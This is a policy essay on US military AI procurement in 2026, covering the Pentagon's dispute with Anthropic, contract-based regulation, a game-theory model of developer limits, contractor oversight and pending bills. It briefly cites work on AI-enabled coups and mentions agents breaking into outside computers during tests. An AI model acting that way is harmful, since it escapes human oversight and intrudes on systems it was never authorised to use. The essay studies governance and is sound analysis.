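The companies had a good argument for immunity. After a terrorist attack, they received an urgent request and were assured that the attorney general had approved it. When customers sued, the government claimed that the details were state secrets, so the companies could not fully explain why they had cooperated. If Congress had left them open to these lawsuits, they might have hesitated to help in the next emergency.

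Large phone companies had dealt with wiretap law for decades. That law already protected them if they had a court order or the right certificate from the Attorney General, so they needed a new law mainly if their documents did not meet its requirements or if secrecy kept them from producing those documents. In March 2004 the White House counsel approved one renewal instead of the Attorney General, and a Senate committee later found that one of the letters to companies cited the counsel's approval. The 2008 act covered that letter too, because it did not require the finding of legality to come from the Attorney General.

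Secrecy was a good reason to let a judge examine the letters privately, but a weaker reason to end the cases without a ruling on whether the surveillance had been legal. Senators Arlen Specter and Sheldon Whitehouse proposed making the government the defendant in place of the companies, which would have protected the companies while the cases continued, but the Senate rejected the proposal. Customers could still sue the government directly, though those cases mostly failed because secrecy prevented the plaintiffs from proving that the NSA had collected their communications.

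An AI developer could face a similar problem. Suppose Pentagon lawyers assure it that using a model to track a city's residents is lawful, and a court later disagrees. An all-lawful-uses clause would not stop the residents from suing the developer, because the residents never agreed to it. The 2008 immunity for companies that assisted Bush's programme would not apply, since it covers only assistance given between September 2001 and January 2007. Congress might pass another immunity law, but the phone companies waited more than two years for theirs, and a small developer might run out of money during a wait that long.

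The most practical lesson is to get the request in writing. The 2008 act protected companies that had cooperated with the programme only if they had acted on a written request, though the legal reasoning behind those requests was disputed. A written request should identify its legal authority and the official who approved it. In June 2026, officials made their first request about Fable 5 by phone. A developer that handed over users' data after a call like that would have much weaker evidence of good faith than AT&T had.

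Immunity also protects only companies that cooperate. The 2008 act did not protect a company like Qwest, which avoided most of the legal risk by refusing but could still lose government business as a result. If AI developers expect Congress to grant immunity for cooperating but no protection for refusing, they have a reason to cooperate even when their own lawyers have doubts.

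## What are the institutional risks of deciding case by case?

A case-by-case decision covers one company, model or contract and does not bind the next. Officials who work this way can use unrelated powers to get the terms they want, and they can keep most of the record from Congress. The events of 2026 are good evidence of both risks. There is less evidence that competition has made developers accept weaker limits, or that today's temporary arrangements will last.

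In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, the procurement-law scholar Tillipman (2026) calls the American approach "regulation by contract". Unlike a statute, which binds everyone it covers until Congress changes it, a contract binds only its signatories, who can rewrite it within days. She adds that the administration is also cutting back the general procurement rules, so more depends on what each company can negotiate. Ordinary federal contracts come with a dispute process, which usually requires the contractor to keep working and claim money later. That process doesn't cover other transaction agreements, so a developer with one has only the remedies it negotiated.

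### Pressure through unrelated powers

If no rule fixes which terms a developer must accept, officials can pressure the developer to accept theirs by threatening penalties outside the contract. Hegseth did this in February when he told Anthropic to accept his clause or face a supply-chain-risk designation. *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that a senior Pentagon official had already told Axios the department would "make sure they pay a price". The day before Hegseth's deadline, ITIF's *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (2026) relayed a warning that such threats would take the dispute beyond ordinary contract negotiation.

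The designation was unusual. Rozenshtein notes that the government had previously issued only one FASCSA exclusion order, against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity company with reported Russian ties. Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) describes the dispute as a sign of how far the administration will go to make large technology companies comply.

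In October, 17 former national security officials asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear Anthropic's case. According to MeriTalk, they argued that no developer can keep a promise to build its products safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation. The officials had served under both parties, though the best known, such as Avril Haines and Jake Sullivan, worked for Democratic presidents.

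It is less clear that a lack of rules caused the pressure. The Pentagon acted under two statutes with written criteria, and officials who want to punish a company can find a way under detailed rules too. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had acted because of the refused term, while the court in California found retaliation. But even on the Pentagon's account, the dispute began because no one outside the two parties had settled what the contract should allow.

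The effect on other companies is also uncertain. A University of Oxford commentary suggested the designation might have a chilling effect across the industry. Yet OpenAI got tighter surveillance wording three days after Hegseth announced the designation. OpenAI was in a good bargaining position that weekend because the Pentagon had just excluded its main supplier, and a smaller company might have been more cautious. The evidence that officials used unrelated powers as leverage is strong, but the evidence that this has changed how other developers behave is only moderate.

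### Two developers and one contract

Altman expected competition to limit what OpenAI could ask for. Tillipman reports that Altman predicted at a staff meeting in early March that at least one rival, probably xAI, would in effect tell the government, "We'll do whatever you want."

A simple game with invented payoffs shows how deciding case by case could weaken every developer's limits. Two developers, A and B, compete for military work worth 10 points of profit. Each can insist on a limit, such as no tracking of residents with purchased data, or accept unrestricted terms. The Pentagon prefers unrestricted terms, so if only one developer accepts them, it gets all the work. If both make the same choice, they split the work. A developer that accepts unrestricted terms loses 3 points because some of its staff and customers object.

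| | B keeps the limit | B accepts unrestricted terms |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the limit** | A 5, B 5 | A 0, B 7 |
| **A accepts unrestricted terms** | A 7, B 0 | A 2, B 2 |

A does better by accepting, whatever B does. If B keeps the limit, A gets 7 points by accepting and 5 by refusing. If B accepts, A gets 2 points by accepting and nothing by refusing. B faces the same choice, so both accept and get 2 points each, although each would get 5 if both kept the limit. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

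The developers could promise each other to keep the limit, but each would gain by breaking the promise. Violations would also be hard to detect, since most contract terms are secret. A pact between competitors to refuse a customer's terms might also violate antitrust law.

A clause required in every contract stops developers from competing on terms, but whether it helps depends on who writes it. If the clause imposes the limit, neither developer can win work by dropping it, and each gets 5 points. If it requires unrestricted terms, both developers sign for 2 points each, since refusing earns them nothing. Hegseth's "any lawful use" instruction was a clause of the second kind.

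### When refusing pays

The game assumes that a developer gains nothing by refusing. Suppose instead that a developer gains 4 points from new customers and recruits if it refuses while its rival accepts. A now prefers to refuse if B accepts, because it gets 4 points instead of 2, but still prefers to accept if B refuses, because it gets 7 instead of 5. The stable result is that one developer accepts and the other refuses, much as OpenAI and Anthropic did in February.

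There is some evidence for such a gain. Tillipman reports that hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position, and that a user boycott of OpenAI helped make Claude the most popular app in Apple's App Store. Anthropic's shares closed 17% above the offer price when it went public on 19 November, although the company says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business (Adevărul). The shares had lost much of that gain by the next morning, when Michael repeated on CNBC that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker. But the share price is poor evidence of what refusing the Pentagon cost or earned Anthropic, because investors were valuing the whole company.

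If a developer lost 6 points by accepting instead of 3, and refusing earned no bonus, each would keep its limit whatever the other did. But if the government threatened a 4-point penalty for refusing, each would again do better by accepting, and both would end up with minus 1 point, worse off than if the Pentagon had never offered the work. By threatening to use unrelated powers, the government can therefore cause a race to accept weaker limits that competition alone would not have caused.

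The actual record is mixed. Google, OpenAI and xAI dropped their guardrails for unclassified work when the Pentagon asked, as the game predicts. But they may have thought the government should decide such things, in which case competition mattered little. OpenAI's decision to tighten its terms in March fits the game badly, because its main rival had just been excluded and OpenAI had little commercial reason to give the Pentagon either less or more than the Pentagon wanted.

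The game is more useful for explaining why, as Rozenshtein points out, one developer's refusal cannot constrain the government.

### Companies and officials making policy together

Where the law doesn't address a use of AI, a developer's product decisions can determine what officials are able to do. Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger made a version of this argument in *Procurement as Policy* (2019), before agencies were buying frontier models. They argued that an agency that buys a machine-learning system also adopts the policy choices its designers built into it, usually without the public comment and stated reasons that a regulation would require.

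One example is OpenAI's March amendment, which added a new surveillance limit. Altman announced the limit by posting a staff memo on X, and Tillipman attributes it to public backlash rather than formal legal review. Even people who support the limit might not want future ones to depend on public anger.

Rozenshtein objects to this kind of private power, comparing it to Lockheed Martin selling the military an F-35 and then choosing its missions. But developers have less power than the comparison suggests. Altman told his staff that they "do not get to make operational decisions", and Tillipman argues that OpenAI's contract lets the Pentagon interpret most of the limits.

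The claim that executives can overrule generals is therefore weak. There is much better evidence for the narrower claim that a few executives and officials settle public policy questions between themselves and Congress finds out afterwards.

### Dependence on a few suppliers

The Pentagon has long depended on Lockheed for the F-35's software and for technical data needed to maintain the jet, even though the company cannot choose its missions. Frontier models can create a similar dependence. Each office that builds its work around the best available model makes a sensible choice, but together these choices can leave the government unable to do without one company.

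Citing the *Washington Post*, Tillipman reports that commanders relied on Claude so heavily that the administration was prepared to use "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready. When the military depends on a model this much, the developer's right to end the contract and the government's right to change supplier have little practical effect.

Case-by-case buying only partly explains the Pentagon's dependence on a few AI developers. Few companies can build a frontier model under any legal system, and a demanding licensing law might leave even fewer. The Pentagon also reduced its dependence on Claude without a new statute, by making agreements with eight companies and moving most of its classified work off Claude within months. Some of those companies mainly host other developers' models, though, so the Pentagon has fewer than eight independent alternatives.

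Dependence could also limit a later government. Rozenshtein imagines a president in 2029 who wants to drop xAI because it refuses to support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement. The Pentagon has already deployed xAI's Grok on classified networks, although a critic Rozenshtein quotes says it has a history of "biased, misleading, antisemitic, and harmful outputs". If military staff have built three years of work around Grok by then, the president may find it too expensive to replace. There is strong evidence that dependence is a real problem, but only weak evidence that general rules would prevent it.

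### Records that overseers cannot see

Congress can oversee a decision only if it knows about the decision and can get the records. For military AI, the developer holds some of those records and much of the expertise needed to understand them.

The agreements are mostly unpublished. Tillipman points out that OpenAI called its arrangement an "agreement", a "contract" and a "deal" without identifying its legal form, which determines how the parties settle disputes and how much the Pentagon must tell Congress.

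Other transaction agreements come with limited reporting duties. As the law stood in 2025, the Pentagon had to notify the defence committees in advance only about prototype projects expected to cost more than $500 million. The four agreements with frontier developers that summer were each worth up to $200 million, well below the threshold. The public can also learn little through freedom-of-information requests, because the law exempts companies' proposals and confidential technical information for five years. The GAO can usually examine the records of agreements worth more than $5 million, except those of some companies new to government work.

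AI may also reduce the number of people who could report misconduct. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that a small group could use AI to replace many of the soldiers and officials whose cooperation it would otherwise need to seize power. Rozenshtein makes the more modest claim that AI could greatly expand presidential authority by allowing mass enforcement and a security apparatus that resists oversight. The surveillance programme of 2001 became public because people who knew about it talked to reporters, and fewer people would need to know about such a programme if a model did the analysis. There seems to be no public evidence that American officials have used a frontier model to get around their own staff, but secrecy could allow them to do so.

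Congress has caused part of the problem. It wrote the reporting thresholds and could lower them, it controls the Pentagon's money, and its committees can read classified documents. Oversight has sometimes worked. The GAO published its findings on 10 Pentagon AI projects in October, and Kessler publicly answered questions about the export-control letter. But this oversight mostly came after the decisions, and a new order from Trump may make future oversight harder.

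### The November order on contractors

On 20 November Trump signed Executive Order 14438, which tells federal contractors how to handle questions from Congress. He relied on his constitutional powers and the main federal procurement law, according to the White House's *Protecting the Executive's Privileges and Enhancing Efficiencies in Federal Contracting* (2026). The order is not specifically about AI. The Los Angeles Times' *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House before responding* (2026) reports that Democrats had just won both chambers of Congress and planned to investigate government contracts, including those with companies linked to Trump's family.

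Suppose a House committee asks OpenAI in January for its full Pentagon contract and its emails with officials about the March amendment. If the order covers OpenAI's agreement, the process would go roughly like this:

1. OpenAI must immediately tell the White House and the Pentagon about the request.
2. They decide which communications are protected by executive privilege, the president's right to keep some internal deliberations confidential. The order sets no time limit for this.
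3. OpenAI must follow their instructions to withhold those communications.
4. If the committee issues a subpoena, OpenAI can obey it and risk losing its contracts, or follow the instructions and risk prosecution for contempt of Congress.

*Trump’s new contractor executive order is an affront to Congress’ oversight authority* (Tillipman, 2026) describes this as a choice between risking the business's survival now and facing contempt proceedings later. The signed contract is probably not privileged, because executive privilege mainly protects advice and deliberation. The order would matter more for the emails, which could show what each side thought the surveillance clause meant.

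OpenAI could not safely rely on the White House's view of the law. Holland & Knight's *Between A Rock And A Hard Place* (2026) explains that executive privilege belongs to the government, and that a court has already rejected the excuse that someone ignored a subpoena because they mistakenly believed privilege applied. The Justice Department has long maintained that it cannot prosecute officials who withhold information on the president's instructions, but its opinions do not address contractors. Steptoe's *New Executive Order Puts Federal Contractors At The Center Of Congressional Oversight* (2026) says the current administration may be unlikely to prosecute a company for following the administration's own instructions. A later administration could, because prosecutors generally have five years to bring charges.

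The White House has a reasonable argument for coordination. If agencies cannot trust contractors to keep communications confidential, they will be "chilled from sharing sensitive information", according to the order, quoted in FedScoop's *Government contractors must alert White House of congressional requests, order says*. A developer fixing a fault in a military system may need to know about the operation in which it occurred. The government also needs a chance to claim privilege before a company hands over documents. The order's threat of penalties is new, but Holland & Knight notes that earlier administrations also expected contractors to consult them, and that the order does not change the duty to obey a valid subpoena.

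Notice alone would address most of these concerns, so the penalties are hard to justify. Tillipman told FedScoop that the order was "clearly unconstitutional". Representative Jamie Raskin, who expects to chair the House Judiciary Committee, called it "unprecedented and blatantly unlawful", according to Mayer Brown's *President Trump Orders Federal Contractors To Route Congressional Requests* (2026). Raskin has an interest in the outcome, and no court seems to have ruled on the order yet.

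It is also unclear how the order will work in practice. It takes effect immediately but is not self-executing, according to Moore & Van Allen's *New Executive Order Requires Federal Contractors to Notify the White House* (2026), so agencies still have to impose the duties on their contractors. The White House budget office must issue guidance but has no deadline. Mayer Brown notes that the order does not define "federal contractor" or "congressional request". A company whose only agreement with the government is an "other transaction agreement" could argue that it is not a federal contractor. But most large AI suppliers also hold ordinary contracts, and few would want to rely on that argument.

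Frontier developers are likely to get such requests. National Law Review's *A Highwire Act* expects Congress to focus particularly on contracts that senior officials negotiated directly or outside normal competition, and the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic and OpenAI fit that description fairly well. Oracle, one of the eight suppliers for classified networks, may be an early test. FedScoop reported that Oracle co-founder Larry Ellison was due to testify on 10 December about health records at the Department of Veterans Affairs.

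The GAO's independence is also in question. Government Executive reports that Trump has nominated Eric Ueland, a senior White House budget official, to lead the GAO for 15 years. Ueland has promised to oversee the administration he helped to run, and he may well do so, but the GAO would be auditing his former colleagues' decisions.

### Temporary arrangements that may last

Temporary arrangements can become permanent because officials come to depend on them, as happened with the Manhattan Project's secrecy and much of Bush's surveillance programme.

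The evidence from 2026 that case-by-case arrangements last is weaker, mainly because little time has passed. Anthropic's promises of early access and joint research, made as part of the talks that ended an 18-day export order, have no published end date. The idea of an any-lawful-use clause spread from Hegseth's January memo to GSA's draft for civilian agencies in about two months. But GSA soon narrowed its draft, and many other arrangements changed just as quickly, so a company planning its next two years might reasonably worry more about arrangements changing than about them becoming permanent.

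Court decisions are the exception. The D.C. Circuit's reading of FASCSA will stand until the full court, the Supreme Court or Congress changes it, so a decision Hegseth made in a few days about one supplier could shape procurement for decades.

### The case for deciding case by case

Early rules can entrench the wrong categories. In October 2023 Biden ordered developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers soon found that they could also improve models by giving them more computing time to answer each question, which the threshold did not measure. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but a statute with the same threshold would have been harder to remove. Such a statute might also have focused on what chatbots tell people and paid little attention to agents that break into other organisations' computers during a test.

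In *SEC v. Chenery* (1947), the US Supreme Court allowed agencies to decide some matters case by case, partly because they may not yet know enough to write a good general rule. But the agency in that case was applying a statute and had to give reasons that a court could check. As far as anyone knows, the White House neither applied a statute nor gave such reasons when it approved OpenAI's first customers for GPT-5.6.

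Officials can also learn from exceptions. When Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 in June, he tested an option between a worldwide ban and an open release. Officials could use it again if it worked, or withdraw it without waiting for Congress if it failed, which is an advantage with a technology that changes every few months. But neither Lutnick's list nor any assessment of how the exception worked has been published. The next official may have to learn the same lesson again, especially if the people who handled the first case have left.

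Individual decisions can also improve accountability. Hegseth signed the Anthropic determination himself, so voters and members of Congress know whom to blame. They would find it harder to hold anyone responsible if an agency had mechanically applied a rule written by earlier officials. Rozenshtein thinks Congress should set the main rules, but he also wants a future president to be free to drop a supplier whose terms conflict with the policies voters chose. A law that protected suppliers' terms too strongly would make that difficult.

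Voters can hold officials accountable this way only if they know what the officials decided. They changed control of Congress in November, but they could not have judged contract terms that almost nobody outside the Pentagon and the companies had read. An official who acts alone and in secret is less answerable than one who applies a published rule, even if the secretive official is closer to an elected leader.

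Flexibility is most useful for technical questions whose answers change with each model, such as how serious a jailbreak is, because a fixed rule could easily be out of date before it took effect. The case for flexibility is much weaker for questions that come up in the same form each time, such as what officials may do to a company that declines a contract or which members of Congress may read the terms, because officials do not need more experience with frontier models to answer them.

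## Which proposed rules would have changed the outcome of these cases?

Most of the rules now before Congress would have changed little. The Senate's provisions on autonomous weapons are the most detailed, but they probably wouldn't have kept Anthropic in the Pentagon's supply chain, and they don't cover releasing or withdrawing a model. A statutory power to stop a release, with a known standard and a deadline, would have made the biggest difference to the June suspension and to OpenAI's staged release of GPT-5.6. No bill granting such a power seems close to passing.

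### The two defence bills

The annual defence authorisation act is the most likely route for any AI rule, because Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades. The fiscal 2027 versions are S. 4784 in the Senate and H.R. 8800 in the House, and no agreed text seems to have appeared by early December. The House vote in July was close, at 219 to 206 according to MeriTalk or 216 to 212 according to Greenberg Traurig.

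The table compares the versions that the two armed services committees approved, as printed in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) and in Bill Sponsor's copy of the House bill. Entries in quotation marks are section titles, which show what a provision covers but not how strict it is.

| Subject | Senate | House |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Rules on human judgment, supervision and manual control | "Update of policy on autonomous and artificial intelligence-enabled systems" (section 1524) |
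| Domestic surveillance | Some protection, in general terms | No section clearly devoted to it |
| Supplier exclusion | "Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk" (section 812) | A section with the same title (1801) |
| Model testing | Trials in realistic conditions by the operational test office | "Artificial Intelligence Model Rapid Deployment Framework" (section 1523) |
| Incidents | A central record of failures and near-misses | "Department of Defense AI incident and vulnerability reporting program" (section 1502) |
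| Dependence on one supplier | "Ensuring competition in artificial intelligence procurement" (section 1637) | No section clearly devoted to it |

According to the Arms Control Association, the Senate's weapons rules would turn the Pentagon's review process for autonomous weapons into law and define "appropriate levels of human judgment" more precisely. An operator would have to be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control, and the system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The text forbids using AI in any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. But it also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, so it regulates autonomous weapons without banning them.

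It is unclear how much of this would apply to the analyst with the ranked target list. One bill on govinfo, the government's document site, defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The analyst's software does not engage targets, so it would fall outside that definition. The Senate Armed Services Committee describes its text as covering "autonomous weapon systems and AI capabilities", which is probably broader, but the committee seems to have set no maximum error rate. The record-keeping rule would also be hard to satisfy fully, because a model's written explanation of a ranking may not match how the model produced it.

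Cost is a serious objection to the testing rule. Hegseth has already halved the operational test office's staff, and the Pentagon's budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds. Congress could assign the office this work without giving it enough staff to do it.

The objection that Congress would intrude on the President's military authority is weaker. The Constitution lets Congress make rules for the armed forces. The nuclear clause leaves the decision with the President and prevents anyone from handing it to software. A rule that delayed a particular operation would be more constitutionally doubtful.

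Representative George Whitesides proposed an amendment on supplier exclusion to the House bill. According to the House Armed Services Committee, it would require the Pentagon to notify a domestic supplier with a facility security clearance when it acts on a supply-chain risk, and to let the supplier respond. It is unclear whether the amendment became part of the bill. Both bills also have sections on banning certain AI developers, but these probably build on last year's ban on DeepSeek and other Chinese developers, not on the dispute with Anthropic.

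Supporters of stricter rules are still trying to influence the final text. In October, *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (Center for American Progress, 2026) called for it to include "robust guardrails". These supporters are competing for attention with lawmakers who want to add limits on chip exports to China. The leaders of both parties in the House support those limits.

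### The stand-alone bills

Several Democrats introduced separate bills on military AI shortly before the Senate committee finished its draft on 10 June. The Republican majority accepted most of the 8 June bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed as the basis of the committee's AI provisions, along with large parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill of 2 June would also have banned AI from choosing targets for nuclear weapons, but the committee did not adopt that ban. Senators Adam Schiff and Elissa Slotkin had bills of their own. The Arms Control Association notes that the committee's text has less specific protections against domestic surveillance than the other Democratic senators' proposals.

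The main House bill on frontier models is the FRONTIER Act, by Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte. The new version would require more reporting of safety incidents, as well as disclosure and audits when a developer uses AI to build new models with little human involvement. The reported changes do not include a power to stop a release.

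A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 came closer to creating such a power. It would require developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to take part in an Energy Department testing programme, and would fine anyone who deployed such a model without taking part at least $1 million a day. But the model would not have to pass, so a developer that cooperated fully could release a model that did badly. The bill also uses the same outdated computing threshold as Biden's order.

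The Leadership Now Project, a business group, goes further in a policy roadmap that Lau and colleagues describe. It wants the government to have the power to halt the deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks. The standard for using that power is hard to write. A detailed list of dangerous capabilities will soon be out of date, but if the law says only "catastrophic risk", officials will have nearly as much discretion as they had in June. Congress could put the general standard in the law and require an agency to publish and update the tests each year.

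None of these stand-alone bills seems to have become law, and any still pending on 3 January 2027 will expire with the current Congress.

### What the elections change

The November elections give Democrats control of committees and investigations from January but not enough votes to legislate alone. By 1 December they held at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to Lau and colleagues. Most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, so Democrats would need four Republicans. Overriding a Trump veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

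The likely new chairs already have positions on military AI. Reed, whose bill became the Senate text, is in line to lead the Senate Armed Services Committee. Adam Smith would lead its House counterpart. Greenberg Traurig reports that Smith listed "examining contracts" awarded to private companies among his topics for oversight. If the current defence bills expire, Reed and Smith can start over with their own drafts. Even if the bills pass, they will write the fiscal 2028 version, which would normally become law around the end of 2027.

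It is less clear who in Congress would handle frontier models. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, had not ruled out a special AI committee by October, but some incoming chairs are lobbying against one to protect their jurisdiction. A new bipartisan caucus of more than two dozen House members plans to assess the causes of AI incidents and help write bills. Whitesides is one of its three leaders, so his idea of giving suppliers notice may return even if the negotiators drop it this month.

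### Rules that need no new statute

The Pentagon could publish a model clause for AI contracts, as the General Services Administration has done for civilian purchases. A useful clause would state which uses the parties exclude and which version of the law applies. It would also provide for a warning or partial suspension before termination, and require the supplier to keep the model running during a handover. The handover requirement would address Michael's fear of losing Claude in the middle of an operation.

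A model clause still has to address the disputed uses. The Pentagon will reject one that excludes autonomous weapons, and Anthropic will reject one that permits every lawful use. The parties could probably agree more easily on the procedural terms, which would at least make a refusal less disruptive.

A neutral procedure could deal with disputes that arise after signing. The closest existing text is section 862 of the House bill, which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) supports. Section 862 would create an ombudsman and a third-party mediation body, but only for disputes over intellectual property. A similar body for disputes over use could have three members with security clearances and three days to decide.

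Suppose OpenAI's filters flag a request to map the movements of people near a base, and the company thinks the request breaks the ban on tracking residents. Making the request wait for the panel's ruling would let the company block it for three days, but if it goes ahead, the tracking may be over before the panel rules. One solution is to let the commander proceed after certifying an urgent military need in writing, and limit the panel to remedies afterwards, such as deleting the data or suspending one office's access. This would answer most of the objection about the President's authority, because the panel could never stop an operation. But it would protect residents less than a court order would.

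Officials could also publish more of the pre-release framework. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. A small water utility could then show that it qualified without knowing anyone at the White House or Anthropic. Publishing these criteria, unlike publishing the hacking threshold, would not help developers game a test. The federation also wants independent assessors. It concedes that they would take time and money but considers this manageable.

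Several drafts would require incident reporting. The Senate's central record would cover failures and near-misses in military systems, while the reworked FRONTIER Act would apply to developers. If the duty to report is broad, someone will have to read many trivial reports, but a narrow duty could miss a case like the Medicare breach. Requiring a short notice for any unauthorised access to an outside system, followed by a full report only in serious cases, would keep the workload down.

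The last proposal is an expiry date for emergency orders. When a federal judge issues a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, it normally lasts no more than 14 days and can usually be extended only once. Commerce could apply a similar limit to is-informed letters by changing its own rules, though a later secretary could change them back. The main objection is that renewal would become routine, as it has with the national emergency over Iran, which presidents have renewed every year since 1979. Renewal would therefore need to require something the first order did not, such as written findings and a chance for the company's cleared staff to see the evidence.

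### The proposals applied to three cases

The table gives estimates of what each proposal would have changed if it had been in force at the start of 2026. The staged release is that of GPT-5.6, for which the White House reportedly approved the first customers.

| Proposal | Exclusion of Anthropic | June suspension | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate weapons rules | Narrower dispute, probably the same result | No change | No change |
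| Specific ban on domestic surveillance | One of two disputes removed | No change | No change |
| Notice to cleared suppliers | Better evidence, probably the same result | No change | No change |
| Model contract clause | Easier separation, perhaps no designation | No change | No change |
| Neutral panel for disputes over use | Little change | No change | No change |
| Published tests and criteria | No change | Probably shorter | Clearer, and perhaps shorter |
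| Mandatory incident reporting | No change | Better record, perhaps the same order | No change |
| Statutory power to stop a release | No change | Narrower order on firmer legal ground | A reasoned decision, but perhaps a longer wait |
| Expiry date for emergency orders | Little change | A few days shorter at most, unless officials lacked evidence | No change |

The Senate rules address Anthropic's weapons objection better than the table suggests. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and an independent trial would have tested its reliability. He might have accepted a clause that let the Pentagon use Claude in such weapons only after the test office approved it. But he also objected to mass surveillance, which the Senate text covers only vaguely, and Hegseth wanted no exceptions.

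A law banning both disputed uses would have made much more difference. An all-lawful-uses clause covers only what the law allows, so Anthropic could have signed Hegseth's clause and kept both limits, and the Pentagon would not have had to accept a private company's conditions. This is the strongest argument for having Congress settle the question, but no text described here bans both uses outright.

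Notice would have let Anthropic answer Michael's fear of a remote shutdown before Hegseth signed, instead of weeks later in court. The exclusion would probably have survived anyway, because the D.C. Circuit upheld it on a different ground, the risk that the model might refuse a task. FASCSA already requires notice except in urgent cases, so a new rule would help mainly with § 3252 unless it also removed the exception for urgent cases. Congress could protect suppliers more directly by stating that openly declining a contract term is not a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon would reply that it then could not keep a model it finds unpredictable out of its contractors' products. The law would therefore have to leave the Pentagon an ordinary way to specify which models contractors may use.

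A neutral panel would have made little difference because the two sides never agreed on terms for it to interpret. The panel might have helped with the smaller dispute over whether Anthropic's existing contract allowed the use of Claude in an overseas operation.

A 14-day expiry date would have had little effect on the June suspension. Counted from Lutnick's first letter, it would have fallen on 26 June, the day he exempted the approved users of Mythos 5 and four days before he lifted the rest of the order. A seven-day limit would have forced him to justify the order on 19 June, while Anthropic was still asking for written evidence. If he had none, both models could have returned about 11 days sooner. FASCSA already requires agency heads to review their exclusions every year, but an exclusion continues unless the agency head changes it. If exclusions expired instead, Hegseth would very likely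 have renewed his.

With a statutory power to stop releases, officials could have suspended Fable 5 for both Americans and foreigners without treating a chatbot's answers as exports. They would have had less reason to include Mythos 5, because the reported fault was in Fable 5's safeguards. If the law had required proof that a model added dangerous capability beyond what other models already offered, Anthropic's finding that weaker models could do the same tasks would have been a good defence. If it had required only a plausible risk, the suspension might have lasted just as long.

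The Remote Access Security Act could make an order like Lutnick's harder to challenge without making it more precise. Officials would still have to show that the model was controlled technology.

The GPT-5.6 entries show that formal rules can do little about informal pressure. An expiry date would not have applied, because the White House issued no order. A review law with a 30-day limit would have given OpenAI a date and a reason, but it could have been slower than the informal process, since Altman was hoping for a general release in about two weeks. Published tests would have helped only if they had existed by June, when officials were still writing them. A simple addition would require any official who asks a developer to delay a release to put the request in writing and send a copy to Congress.

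### Which proposals conflict?

The two defence bills may conflict over speed. The House provision on rapid deployment and Hegseth's 30-day target both favour getting new models to users quickly, while the Senate wants realistic trials against an adaptive enemy. The Pentagon could meet both aims by releasing a model quickly for office work and testing it longer before using it for targeting, but the final bill would have to distinguish between those uses.

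The Leadership Now Project asks for both incident reporting and liability, but the two conflict because the fear of lawsuits discourages candid reports. Aviation has a workable compromise, in which plaintiffs can sue an airline for damages after a crash but can't use the accident board's report as evidence. Congress could protect AI incident reports the same way while leaving the underlying logs open to the courts.

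A power to stop releases would also endanger the technical cooperation that the voluntary framework depends on. If an order had an expiry date, it could lapse while the danger remained. Letting a judge with a security clearance extend the order would deal with that, but the court would have to assess a technical risk within days.

Trahan's draft would override only state AI laws that are weaker than the federal one, so a developer that complied with the federal law could still face a stricter one in California. Supporters of a single national standard would object, and Democrats may need their votes in the Senate.
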